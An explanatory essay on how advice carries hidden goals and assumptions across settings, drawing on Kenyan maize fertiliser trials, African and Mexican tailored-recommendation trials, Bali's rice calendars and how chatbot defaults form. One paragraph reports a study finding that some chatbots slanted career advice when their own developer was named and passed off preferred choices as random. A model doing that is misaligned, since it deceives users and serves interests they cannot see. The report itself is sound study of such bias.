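# Unstated values and assumptions in AI advice used across cultures and settings

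## How advice carries goals and assumptions

An adviser is any person, organisation or AI system that recommends what to do. Every piece of advice has an objective, which is what the adviser is trying to maximise or protect, such as crop yield, profit or a person's freedom to choose. Advice also depends on silent assumptions, which are conditions that the adviser does not state but that must hold for the advice to be good. For example, "Plant this variety in the first week of the rains" is good advice if the farmer wants a large harvest, can afford the seed and has enough labour that week.

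People who live in the same place and want much the same things don't need to spell out the goals and assumptions behind their advice. Problems arise when someone develops advice in one setting, the origin setting, and someone else uses it in another, the destination setting. A mismatch is a difference between the two settings, in objective or in circumstances, that makes the advice worse for the user. Agricultural extension services have moved advice between settings for decades. Large language models, the text-trained AI systems behind today's chatbots, now do so in medicine, business, farming and private life.

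### Extension services

An extension service is an organisation, usually public, that brings research-based advice to farmers. Its field staff visit villages and explain new seed, fertilisers and methods. Anderson and Feder (2004), in *Agricultural Extension*, put their number at nearly a million worldwide, more than 90 per cent of them in developing economies. The aims they list for extension include helping farmers clarify their own goals and stimulating "desirable agricultural development". These two aims can conflict, because a ministry that wants cheap grain for its cities may not find the same development desirable as a family that wants enough to eat every year.

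According to Anderson and Feder, farmers have reason to adopt a new technology when it suits their land and means, the inputs are on sale, and the profit comes at a risk they can accept. These conditions vary even within a small area, with soil, elevation, microclimate and what each farmer can afford. An officer with thousands of farmers to reach cannot assess them farm by farm, but there are two ways to simplify the task. One is a blanket recommendation, which is the same advice for a whole region, whatever the differences between its farms. The other is an input package, a fixed set of seed, fertiliser, pesticide and instructions that a service promotes together.

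Either could work well enough if the farmers it did not suit could report back. Anderson and Feder describe several reasons why they often cannot. Field officers can meet only a few farmers and tend to choose the larger and better-off ones, so the farms they know best are not typical. The researchers who develop the advice usually work in separate institutes, where careers depend on recognition from other scientists. Managers track budgets and staffing because it is hard to tell how much of a harvest came from the advice and how much from the weather or prices. Farmers can easily see whether the advice was any good, but the services are seldom accountable to them. Some officers also earn commission on the inputs they promote, which adds a goal that the farmer may not know about.

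Extension can still be useful despite these problems. Anderson and Feder cite a pooled analysis of 289 studies of agricultural research and extension in which the median rate of return on extension spending was 58 per cent. They also warn that the data are poor and that programmes range from highly effective to ineffective. Even with a median return this high, much of the advice could have been unsuitable for the farmers who received it.

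### How a chatbot comes to have defaults

A default is what an AI system assumes or recommends when the user has not said otherwise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls defaults the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has specified a preference, and acknowledges that the assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". If someone asks a chatbot whether to borrow money for fertiliser, the answer will assume some interest rate and some degree of fear of debt.

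An AI system first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and it picks up the assumptions in that text along with the grammar. Developers then fine-tune it on example questions paired with good answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how this changes the values a model expresses. They saved copies of small open models at intervals during training and asked each copy 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. Another model classified the answers as support, neutral or oppose.

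The choice of training examples strongly affected how models answered questions about immigration. When one model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer rose by 0.38, with nearly all of the increase in the first tenth of training. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, gained only 0.01 in neutrality and moved 0.15 towards support. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, the older chatbot whose replies fill WildChat. If they are right, a developer who used WildChat only to make a model's conversation more natural would also have copied the cautious stance of another company's chatbot.

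In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers, and further training pushes the system towards the answers they chose. Bhatia and colleagues found that this stage usually has little effect on the values a model expresses, because the chosen and rejected answers in standard collections tend to express the same values. There were exceptions, such as one training method that raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. When they built pairs that did differ in values, training on the ratings could substantially change the values the model expressed.

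Leanings from the text a model first learned from can also survive training on people's ratings. Developers often use these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and scores the chatbot's answers during training. The reward model is itself built from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It scored every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about love and relationships. In one earlier comparison, the Llama-based model's top answer was "Freedom" and the Gemma-based model's was "Love",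 although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, they needed roughly 100,000 rated pairs of answers to reduce the gap between the two families. A third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

The two studies establish that a default can get into a system without anyone deciding on it. However, the models that both teams trained are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and it is unclear how much a preference for one word over another matters to somebody asking about a loan.

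Other defaults are deliberate. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave. Its own fixed rules come first, then its system-level instructions, then those of the developer (the business that builds an application on the model), then the user's, and last, guidelines that context can override without an explicit instruction. OpenAI writes that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts", and that users may be unaware of the developer's instructions and may have different goals. For example, a farm-supply company could tell its chatbot to recommend only products the company stocks, and a farmer would see the recommendation but not the instruction.

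Even a default that looks like plain helpfulness reflects a value judgment. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. It approves of a reply that starts on the plan and rejects one that opens with ethical questions. A person could defend either reply, depending on how much weight they give the user's autonomy. OpenAI says more generally that greater intelligence does not determine which trade-offs between values a model should make.

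Such defaults can change quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of one ChatGPT model more conversational by changing its system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation (*Model Release Notes*). Users could still choose another style in the settings. In October, OpenAI revised its whole Model Spec, the framework for how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision includes guidance on inferring preferences from conversations and memories, and a default of following relevant social norms. The chatbot still has to work out which norms are relevant to each user. Mowshowitz (2026),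 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

Finally, many chatbots look things up before answering. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, instructions in a retrieved document have no authority over the model by default, but the model can still base its answer on the document's content. In November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI began offering developers healthcare versions of its models that can search a dedicated medical index and cite what they find. If the guidelines in such an index came mostly from well-equipped hospitals, the advice would tend to assume that kind of hospital, even if every citation were accurate.

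A user reading a single answer is unlikely to notice the goals and assumptions behind it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested models for hidden biases by sending them prompts that differed in one detail that should not have affected the answer. In one test, a user was considering a move to a less interesting job and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Anthropic's Claude models changed how much they stressed interesting work depending on whether Anthropic was among the employers named; OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias. In another test, users asked for a random choice between two leisure activities. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher when asked separately, and mostly presented the choice as random. Each answer looked neutral by itself, and the biases appeared only when answers were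 compared. Many of the biases were small, some of the tasks were artificial, and Betley and colleagues developed most of the tasks on Claude first, so the results do not rank the companies.

### What a mismatch costs

A short formula makes the cost of a mismatch exact. Let U_o be the adviser's objective, written as a score for how good an outcome is, and let c_o be the circumstances the adviser has in mind. The adviser recommends whatever action scores highest on U_o in c_o. The user has an objective U_d and lives in circumstances c_d. (The letters stand for origin and destination.) Then:

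loss = U_d(best local action, c_d) − U_d(advised action, c_d)

The best local action is the one available to the user that best serves the user's own objective. If the advised action is also the best local one, the loss is zero, however much the two settings differ. Plenty of advice works across settings. For example, boiling water that may be unsafe is a good idea nearly everywhere.

An invented example gives the formula some numbers. An adviser has to recommend one of two seeds, and the harvests, in sacks of grain per plot, are these:

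| | Good year | Bad year | Average if half the years are bad | Average if three in four are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Seed B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

The adviser wants the largest average harvest and works where good and bad years are equally common. Seed A has the higher average harvest there, 6 to 5.5, so the adviser recommends it.

Suppose the same advice goes to a household in the same climate that needs 4 sacks every year to feed itself. Seed B always delivers that, but seed A falls 2 sacks short in half of all years. If the household scores a seed by the share of years in which it has enough, B scores 1 and A scores 0.5, so following the advice lowers its score by 0.5. The adviser, who looks at the average harvest over many seasons, will record a gain of half a sack a year and may well report a success.

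A household with a dry granary or cheap credit might still sensibly choose seed A, because one good year leaves 6 spare sacks, enough to cover the shortfall in three bad years. One unstated assumption behind advice based on averages is therefore that the farmer can carry grain or money from one year to the next.

### Four kinds of mismatch

The adviser was right about the seeds and the weather but maximised something other than what the household wanted, which was to be sure of 4 sacks a year. Kenya's official maize package had the same problem where the goal was profit rather than food security, because it raised yields at a loss.

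Advice can hurt even a user who fully shares the adviser's objective if it assumes facts that don't hold where the user lives. Suppose the user also wants the largest average harvest, but farms in a drier valley where three years in four are bad. Seed A now averages 4 sacks and seed B 5.25, so following the advice to plant A lowers the average harvest by 1.25 sacks a year. Seed B becomes the better choice once bad years exceed four-sevenths of the total, about 57 per cent, which is not far from the 50 per cent the adviser assumed. Differences in soil, pests and prices can also change which choice is best. A demonstration plot may not reveal the problem, because in any good year A still yields 10 sacks to B's 6.

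Advice also carries assumptions about the user's means, or what they can buy or do. Suppose seed A gives the harvests in the table only with fertiliser, which the household cannot afford. Without fertiliser, A yields 5 sacks in a good year and 1 in a bad one, an average of 3 where good and bad years are equally common. If the household follows the part of the advice it can afford and plants A without fertiliser, it harvests on average 2.5 sacks a year less than it would with seed B.

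A mismatch in functions is the hardest to see. It occurs when the advice replaces a local practice that served a purpose nobody had noticed. Perhaps seed B grows on long straw, which feeds the ox that pulls the plough, while seed A produces much less straw. The first harvest of seed A is good, but by the following spring the ox is too underfed to work. Asking the household about its goals beforehand might not have helped, since the straw had always come with the grain and no one thought of it as a goal.

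In practice these overlap. A household's lack of cash for fertiliser, for example, is arguably also a fact about the place where the advice is used. Separating them is still useful because different checks detect them. A conversation about goals may reveal a difference in objective, but a rainfall record will not, and the trouble with the straw might show up only in a trial that runs into a second season.

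All of them differ from factual error. If someone at the research station misread the scales and seed A yields 5 and 1 everywhere, with or without fertiliser, then recommending it was a mistake at the origin too. The two can be told apart by applying the formula in the origin setting, with the adviser's own objective and circumstances, where only erroneous advice leads to a loss. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly distinguishes pursuing the wrong objective from making errors in execution, such as stating the wrong dose of a medicine, although it also counts being tricked by malicious instructions under the wrong objective. The test is hard to run in practice, because someone who sees only a poor harvest at the destination cannot tell whether the advice was mismatched, was wrong from the start, or was good but met a bad year.

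## Kenya's official maize package: higher yields at a loss

Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommends that maize farmers plant hybrid seed and apply fertiliser. Hybrid seed, made by crossing selected parent lines, gives larger harvests than traditional seed, but farmers have to buy it again every season because seed saved from the crop loses most of the advantage. The ministry's evidence comes from experimental farms, where hybrid seed and fertiliser raised yields by 40 to 100 per cent. For years, field officers brought this kind of advice to villages under an extension system called Training and Visit.

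Many farmers did not follow the package. In a sample from Busia, a poor rural district in western Kenya, only 24 per cent had used fertiliser in the past year and 17 per cent had used hybrid seed. They might have been passing up a large gain, or the package might have been worth less to them than results from the experimental farms suggested. To find out, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson tested the package on ordinary farms in the district (*How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, 2008).

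### The Busia trials

The trials ran for six growing seasons from July 2000. International Child Support, a Dutch charity, picked farmers at random from lists of parents at local schools. On each farm a field officer measured three adjacent plots of 30 square metres, and each plot got its treatment by random draw. The comparison plot had traditional seed and no fertiliser. The plots had the same soil, rain and farmer, so the treatment was the most likely cause of any consistent difference in harvest.

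The charity paid for the inputs, and its staff helped to apply them and weighed the maize. Otherwise the farmers worked the plots as usual. According to *Rates of Return to Fertilizer*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials, the full package was hybrid seed, a teaspoon of one fertiliser at planting, and a teaspoon of another about two months later as top dressing (fertiliser added to a growing crop). Only the first two trials included the full package. Several trials compared doses of top dressing without hybrid seed: the official teaspoon per planting hole, the half-teaspoon that some extension officers advised, and a quarter-teaspoon.

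| Treatment | Plots | Mean rise in yield (standard error) | Median rise in yield | Mean return over the season (standard error) | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-teaspoon | 112 | 28.1% (6.8) | 8.9% | 4.8% (38.8) | −27.7% |
| Half-teaspoon | 202 | 47.6% (6.1) | 24.3% | 36.0% (16.9) | 23.9% |
| One teaspoon | 274 | 63.1% (8.2) | 30.6% | −10.8% (8.4) | −16.9% |
| Full package | 85 | 90.6% (15.4) | 48.7% | −38.9% (10.4) | −49.4% |

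The full package nearly doubled the average harvest, but farmers paying for it themselves would have lost 39 per cent of what they spent. A standard error measures how far chance might have moved an average, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. On that basis, the package's true return was probably between −60 and −18 per cent, a clear loss. A full teaspoon may have broken even, and the result for a quarter-teaspoon is too imprecise to support a conclusion. The half-teaspoon probably made money, though the return could have been anywhere from 2 to 70 per cent.

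The medians are lower than the means throughout because some farms did much better than the rest. With a quarter-teaspoon, the average return was slightly positive, but more than half of the farms lost money.

The evidence on the package comes from only two seasons, while the half-teaspoon result draws partly on other seasons, so some of the gap between the two results could reflect the weather or prices of particular years. The package also changed the seed and added a second fertiliser at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which was the worse buy.

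### From harvest to profit

The return in the table compares the value of the extra maize with what the inputs cost:

return = (value of extra maize − cost of inputs) / cost of inputs

The formula printed in the paper multiplies this by 100 to make a percentage and then mistakenly subtracts another 100. If Duflo and colleagues had calculated returns that way, the package's −38.9 would mean a profit of 61 per cent, but their other figures match a calculation without the second subtraction. They estimate that an average holding of 0.93 acres produces maize worth about 8,000 Kenyan shillings (Ksh) without fertiliser or hybrid seed, and that a half-teaspoon of fertiliser adds about Ksh 1,100 to income after paying for the fertiliser. A 47.6 per cent larger harvest is worth about Ksh 3,800 more. At a return of 36 per cent, the fertiliser must have cost about Ksh 2,800, which leaves a gain of Ksh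 1,000, close to their estimate. The printed formula would put the gain at about Ksh 2,200.

The same arithmetic gives a rough account for each treatment on that farm:

| Treatment | Value of extra maize (Ksh) | Implied cost of inputs (Ksh) | Profit or loss (Ksh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-teaspoon | 2,250 | 2,150 | +100 |
| Half-teaspoon | 3,800 | 2,800 | +1,000 |
| One teaspoon | 5,050 | 5,650 | −600 |
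| Full package | 7,250 | 11,850 | −4,600 |

A farmer who used the full package on their whole farm would harvest maize worth Ksh 15,250 and have Ksh 3,400 left after paying for the inputs, compared with Ksh 8,000 if they used none of it. The costs are approximate because they combine averages from different farms and seasons. For instance, a half-teaspoon should cost twice as much as a quarter-teaspoon, but in these figures it does not.

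Higher yields can bring lower profits because each additional spoonful of fertiliser adds less maize than the one before. On these figures, a half-teaspoon adds maize worth Ksh 3,800. Doubling the dose adds only about Ksh 1,250 more, though the second half-teaspoon costs about as much as the first. Let f(x) be the harvest from an amount x of fertiliser, p the price of maize and w the price of fertiliser. A researcher who wants the largest harvest keeps adding fertiliser until f′(x) = 0, when more of it no longer helps. Unless fertiliser is free, a farmer who wants the largest profit stops sooner, when p·f′(x) = w and the last spoonful adds just enough maize to cover its cost.

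These results depend on the price of maize. Most farmers in the sample ran out of their own maize and had to buy more before the next harvest, when it was scarce and expensive. Duflo and colleagues therefore valued the extra maize at its price just before that harvest, which was Ksh 40 for a tin of about two kilograms after one of the year's two seasons and Ksh 25 after the other. This is reasonable for a family that stores its grain, and it favours fertiliser. Even so, maize would have had to be 64 per cent more expensive for the package to break even. The profit on a half-teaspoon disappears if the price is about 26 per cent lower, so a family that has to sell at harvest to pay school fees could easily lose money even on this dose, the best in the trial.

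The calculation also leaves out labour. Farmers reported spending no more time weeding the treated plots, and field officers saw no difference either. Duflo and colleagues assumed that spreading the fertiliser and harvesting the extra maize took little time. Counting this time would lower every return in the table, so it could weaken the case for the half-teaspoon but could not make the package profitable.

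### Where the mismatch lay

The package worked in Busia as a way to grow more maize. It raised yields by an average of 91 per cent, near the top of the range from the experimental farms, though Busia's fields may well have been worse than the research station's. It lost money because it had been judged by the harvest, while the farmers had to pay for the inputs. If the farmer's objective is profit, the mismatch cost the example farm about Ksh 5,600 a season, the difference between gaining Ksh 1,000 with the half-teaspoon and losing Ksh 4,600 with the package.

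Duflo and colleagues measured success by profit and did not use a ranking exercise or a choice experiment to find out what mattered most to the farmers. Many families may have cared more about having enough to eat. The package would have served them badly too, because the money it cost could have bought, at the pre-harvest price, about 1.6 times as much maize as the package added to the crop. But they would have had to hold on to that money for months, which is hard for a poor household. In related work, Duflo and colleagues offered farmers fertiliser at the full market price, with free delivery, straight after the harvest, when they had cash. The share using fertiliser rose by at least a third, about as much as with a 50 per cent discount.

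If the ministry wanted the larger harvest to feed the cities, it could have spared farmers the loss, on the average figures, by paying about 39 per cent of the input costs. Recommending the package at full price left farmers to pay for a national goal. Most declined the package, and on this evidence they were right to, although many probably missed a modest profit from a smaller dose of fertiliser.

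### How much farms differ

The package could have been profitable on many farms even though it lost money on average. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it may be profitable for farmers who can supply whatever else the crop needs. However, they found little evidence that returns to top dressing differed consistently between farms. Education, income, land and past fertiliser use did not reliably predict a farmer's return, and together with location they accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation. Among the 61 farmers who took part in two trials, those who did well in one did no better than the others in the second.

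This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Harvests from plots of 30 square metres are erratic, and the standard error for the half-teaspoon implies that individual returns typically lay some 240 percentage points from the average. That much noise could easily hide real differences between farms. The repeat trials are also inconclusive. The estimate should have been near 1 if a farm's advantage carried over in full from one trial to the next, and near 0 if none of it did. It was −0.31 with a standard error of 0.82, which is compatible with both.

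Studies of wider areas found large differences between farms. Suri (2009), in *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption*, followed maize-growing households across 22 Kenyan districts from 1996 to 2004. At least 30 per cent of them took up or dropped hybrid seed between one survey and the next. Suri used these changes to estimate how much each household would gain from hybrid seed, including those that never planted it. The average gain in yield was 60 per cent, but for some farmers it was about 150 per cent and for many it was close to zero or negative. The small group with the most to gain did not use hybrid seed because they lived far from the shops that sold seed and fertiliser, and the cost of getting there cancelled the benefit. Marenya and Barrett (2009) found that returns to fertiliser in Kenya depended on the soil, particularly on how much organic matter it contained.

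The two sets of results are compatible. Farms within one district may be more alike than farms across a whole country, and hybrid seed may suit some places much better than others even if a little top dressing works nearly everywhere. Suri's estimates also depend on a statistical model of how farmers choose their seed, whereas the Busia team measured returns directly, though with noise.

### Trials of tailored recommendations

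Half a teaspoon of fertiliser would have been a better blanket recommendation for Busia than a whole one, and discovering this would not have required soil tests. But if farms differ as much as Suri's estimates suggest, any single dose will be wrong for many of them. The obvious remedy is a separate recommendation for each field, which researchers have now tried in several randomised trials. The clearest rise in profit was 14 per cent, in Nigeria, and it occurred only when farmers also learned how much their returns might vary.

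*Digital extension, price risk, and farm performance* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2021) describes the Nigerian trial, which covered 792 households in 99 villages. A third of the villages received the standard advice for the region. In another third, extension officers used an app called Nutrient Expert, which uses a field's history, soil and local prices to calculate how much fertiliser to apply and the expected return. That calculation assumed that maize would sell after harvest at its planting-time price. Farmers in the remaining villages got the app's advice along with a low, a middle and a high maize price, based on nine years of records, and the expected return at each.

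After two years, the app's advice alone had raised yields by about 0.2 tonnes per hectare, but the increase in profit was too small to distinguish from chance. Among farmers who also saw the range of prices, yields rose by almost 0.4 tonnes and profit by 20,827 naira (about 68 US dollars) per hectare. This was a stricter test than the one in Busia, because Oyinbo and colleagues counted family labour as a cost and valued maize at harvest-time prices.

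It is less clear that tailoring produced the gain. The price records were the same for every farmer who received them, and so was the advice on when and where to apply fertiliser. Farmers adopted that advice more readily than the higher doses, and the comparison villages did not get it. *Sustainable maize intensification through site-specific nutrient management advice* (Maertens, Oyinbo and colleagues, 2023) gives the app's average recommendation for 2018 as roughly 250 kilograms of nutrients per hectare. The blanket recommendation was 240, and farmers had been using around 100. Oyinbo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate group receiving only the general advice would have allowed firmer conclusions. The more successful version of the advice explicitly stated the future price of maize, which the other version had assumed without saying so.

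The Ethiopian evidence on profit is inconsistent. Ayalew, Chamberlin and Newman (2020), in *Site-Specific Agronomic Information and Technology Adoption*, gave maize growers recommendations for their own fields and found that yields rose by about 15 per cent, or half a tonne per hectare. Adding free crop insurance made no difference. They found no evidence of higher profits or living standards, possibly because they surveyed households so soon after the harvest. The abstract of a later version, on the website of the food policy research institute IFPRI, reports that profits rose but not by how much. Maertens and colleagues put the gains in net revenue across three African trials, including this one, at 14 to 23 per cent, but gave no separate figure for Ethiopia.

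Corral, Giné and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomy and Specificity in Agricultural Technology Adoption*, tested soils in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala and found that farmers were using 77 per cent more urea, a nitrogen fertiliser, than they needed and only 28 per cent of the recommended potassium chloride. Recommendations and visits from extension workers alone did not measurably change yields or profits. Farmers who also received inputs worth about 150 dollars harvested 12 to 17 per cent more, despite a drought, but the rise in their profits was not statistically significant.

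In the Mexican trial, some farmers got a recommendation for their own plot and others got an average for their area. The individual recommendations did no better on yield or profit, even though most of the variation in soil was within areas, which should have given them an advantage. Practical obstacles may explain part of this. According to UC Davis' *Fertilizer Recommendations and In-kind Subsidies Increase Uptake and Yields among Maize Farmers*, the recommended mixes were not on sale locally, and the project had to arrange for dealers to mix them. Only 7 per cent of farmers without a subsidy took up the tailored package, compared with over 75 per cent of those with one.

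The most recent trial, from Malawi, shows what farmers buy when they have both a recommendation and the money to follow it. *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations* (Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,034 households in 113 villages. Some received a soil test and a recommendation, others received the same plus a fertiliser voucher worth about 100 dollars, and the rest waited a year for their results. The recommendation alone had no measurable effect, even though 97 per cent of those farmers remembered receiving it and most found it easy to understand.

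The voucher raised maize growers' profits by about 190,000 kwacha, to 50 per cent above those of the comparison group. Roughly half of the extra profit was money that households saved because the voucher paid for fertiliser they would otherwise have bought themselves. Little of the gain came from tailoring. Farmers spent their vouchers on the two products in Malawi's standard subsidy package, in almost exactly the standard proportions, regardless of their soil test results. Potassium products were recommended for about 900 plots, but hardly anyone applied them. Assefa and colleagues could not tell whether farmers distrusted the unfamiliar products or the shops did not stock them. Only 14 per cent of voucher users said the voucher covered everything on their list.

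Farmers do sometimes switch products. Assefa and colleagues cite a trial in Tanzania, where 92 per cent of plots lacked sulphur. Four per cent of farmers given only a voucher used a fertiliser that supplied it, compared with 50 per cent of those given a voucher and a recommendation. They also describe a simpler tool from Bangladesh, a chart for judging from a rice leaf's colour whether the crop needs more nitrogen. It reduced urea use by 8 per cent with no loss of yield, which saves farmers money without their having to buy something new.

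As in Busia, whether Malawi's voucher was worth its cost depends on the price of maize. The vouchers cost 170,000 kwacha each, not counting the soil test, and produced an extra 151 kilograms of maize per household. At the 750 kwacha a kilogram that farmers typically received, the extra maize was worth about 113,000 kwacha. It would have to be worth 1,126 kwacha a kilogram to cover the cost of the voucher. Families buying maize later in the year paid as much as 1,360.

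## Bali's rice programme and the planting calendars it displaced

A farmer in Busia who bought the maize package was likely to lose money whatever the neighbours planted, but on the Indonesian island of Bali, the success of a rice crop depends heavily on when the neighbours plant theirs. In the 1970s the government told Balinese farmers to grow new varieties as often as they could, and the farmers stopped using the shared calendars that had coordinated their planting. Pest outbreaks and water shortages followed.

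### What the programme required

Indonesia was importing rice in the 1960s and wanted to feed itself. It relied mainly on a national programme called Bimas, or Mass Guidance, which promoted high-yielding varieties along with the chemicals they needed. Judged by national rice output, the policy worked. According to Rice Today's *Prosperity, pollution, and the green revolution*, traditional methods had yielded about 3 tonnes per hectare on irrigated land, and the programme roughly doubled production. *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* describes a threefold rise in the country's rice output, with new seed and better irrigation contributing most.

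The fullest account of what happened in Bali is Stephen Lansing's *Priests and programmers* (1991). Lansing, an anthropologist, went to the island in 1979 to study temple rituals and found farmers preoccupied with their failing crops. Officials had forbidden them to plant native rice, which matures slowly and yields less grain. The law required two or three crops a year of the new varieties, and farmers were to drop their traditional cropping patterns. *Balinese rice production*, by Schill, Ran and Ospina, explains that the seed came as part of a package of farm inputs. The Boston Globe's *Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail* (1994) adds that fertiliser and pesticide were sold at subsidised prices. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70 per cent of the rice terraces in south-central Bali, according to Lansing and Miller's *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (2004).

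Lansing and Miller trace this policy to consultants from the Asian Development Bank. In Lansing's book, the Bank's main involvement comes later, with the Bali Irrigation Project, which the Bank launched in 1979 after a series of studies by consultants. The project included a new irrigation schedule to suit the faster-growing rice.

Harvests rose at first. Then district offices began to report "chaos in the water scheduling" and "explosions of pest populations". An insect, the brown planthopper, devastated IR-8, one of the first new varieties, so farmers switched to IR-36, which resisted it. The tungro virus soon overwhelmed IR-36. The next variety, PB-50, withstood tungro but fell to a fungus. The Boston Globe dates the first infestations to the mid-1970s. Lansing and Miller date the steepest drop in output to 1982–85 and report that pests destroyed nearly the whole crop in some areas, though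 losses in those areas don't indicate the average harvest. Farmers remember the time as *poso*, a word for hunger and failed harvests.

### Subaks and water temples

Balinese farmers grow rice on hillside terraces and water them from canals, which branch off the rivers at low dams called weirs. The farmers who share a water source form a subak, an association that divides the water, maintains the canals and coordinates planting. According to Brooks, Reyes-García and Burnside (2017), in *Re-examining balinese subaks through the lens of cultural multilevel selection*, a subak has 50 to 400 farmers and covers from 4 to more than 800 hectares. Bali had over 1,200 subaks in the 1980s, with 100,000 hectares of irrigated land, according to *The Balinese Subak*.

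Subaks make many of their joint decisions at water temples, where farmers also bring offerings to the gods of agriculture. Each farmer has a small shrine where water enters the fields, each subak has its own temple, and subaks that use the same weir or stretch of river share larger temples. The highest temple is the Temple of the Crater Lake on the volcano Batur, home of the goddess who the Balinese believe gives them their irrigation water. Its priests settle disputes and advise on new canals. Lansing and Miller describe a group of ten subaks on the Petanu river, covering 350 hectares, whose representatives meet once a year at their regional temple to choose a cropping pattern.

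Lansing recorded one such pattern, in which the subaks form three groups. All three grow rice in the rainy season. In the dry season, one group has guaranteed water for a second rice crop, and another gets water every fifth day and grows vegetables. The third plants rice or vegetables, depending on the water supply.

The calendar has to balance water supply against pest control. Dry fields need the most water at the start of planting, when they are soaked, so farmers downstream may go short if everybody plants at once. But if farmers stagger their planting, the insects, rats and diseases in one field always have another crop nearby to move to. A shared fallow, when no field over a wide area carries rice, starves these pests. Lansing and Miller give pest losses of around 1 per cent where farmers harvest together, against more than 50 per cent where they crop continually.

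Most terraces already produced two crops a year before the Dutch colonised the island. The programme removed the shared pause between crops by having farmers replant straight after each harvest.

### Two farmers on one river

An upstream farmer takes water first and could ignore the farmers downstream. Lansing and Miller use game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another, to explain why the upstream farmer may still benefit from cooperating. Their model has one farmer upstream and one downstream, and each plants on date A or date B. An undamaged harvest counts as 1.

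If they plant on the same date, the upstream farmer gets a full harvest and the downstream farmer loses a share δ to water shortage. If they choose different dates, there is enough water for both, but pests move between the fields and each farmer loses a share ρ. The upstream farmer's harvest comes first in each cell:

| | Downstream plants on A | Downstream plants on B |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream plants on A | 1, 1 − δ | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ |
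| Upstream plants on B | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ | 1, 1 − δ |

The upstream farmer always prefers to plant together, because 1 is more than 1 − ρ. The downstream farmer gets 1 − δ from planting together and 1 − ρ from planting apart, and so prefers to plant together only if the water loss, δ, is smaller than the pest loss, ρ.

In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. When δ is no greater than ρ, planting together is an equilibrium on either date, A or B. When δ is greater than ρ, neither is stable, because the upstream farmer wants to match the other's date and the downstream farmer wants to avoid it. The only equilibrium then is for each to pick a date at random, with equal odds. They plant on the same date half the time, so their combined harvest averages 2 − δ/2 − ρ.

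Suppose a full harvest is 10 sacks and planting together costs the downstream farmer 4 of them. The outcome then depends on how bad the pests are:

| Each farmer's pest loss when planting apart | Harvests if they plant together | Harvests if they plant apart | Downstream farmer prefers | Combined harvest in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 sacks | 10 + 6 = 16 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Together | 16, once they agree on a date |
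| 3 sacks | 10 + 6 = 16 | 7 + 7 = 14 | Apart | 15 on average |
| 1 sack | 10 + 6 = 16 | 9 + 9 = 18 | Apart | 17 on average |

With a pest loss of 5 sacks, both farmers want to plant at the same time and only need to agree on a date. If they have no way to agree, they might choose at random, which would leave both worse off. Lansing and Miller argue that the temples solve this problem by announcing a date, and that they need no power to punish because each farmer gains by following it.

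When the pest loss is 3 sacks, planting together would still produce the larger combined harvest, but the downstream farmer can gain a sack by planting apart. The upstream farmer can prevent this by leaving more water in the canal. If the upstream farmer loses 1.2 sacks by doing so and the downstream farmer gains as much, they harvest 8.8 and 7.2, both more than the 7 they would each get by planting apart. Lansing and Miller show that such a bargain is possible whenever the pest loss is between half the water loss and all of it. Without a bargain, worse pests could raise the combined harvest. Increasing the pest loss from 3 sacks to 5 would lead both farmers to plant together and raise the average total from 15 to 16, though the downstream farmer's average would fall from 6.5 to 6.

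When pests take only 1 sack, planting apart gives the best total, and an adviser who ended a common calendar would do no harm.

The game also helps explain why better seed could leave farmers worse off. A variety that raises every harvest by the same percentage doesn't change the farmers' incentives. But Lansing and Miller note that the new varieties tended to be much more vulnerable to pests, which makes planting at the same time more valuable. Suppose a new variety yields 15 sacks per farmer instead of 10, but the two farmers plant at different times and lose half. They harvest 15 sacks between them, one fewer than with the old rice on a shared calendar.

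A 1998 survey gave the model some support. Researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were the worse problem. Within each subak, the farmers nearest the water source were split about evenly, while nearly all of those in the middle and at the lower end said water shortages. Six of the subaks formed upstream and downstream pairs, in which the upstream farmers worried more about pests and the downstream farmers more about water. Video recordings of monthly meetings also show that the heads of upstream subaks were more willing to synchronise when they feared pests. Subaks coordinated more in years of heavy pest damage and less in years of light rain.

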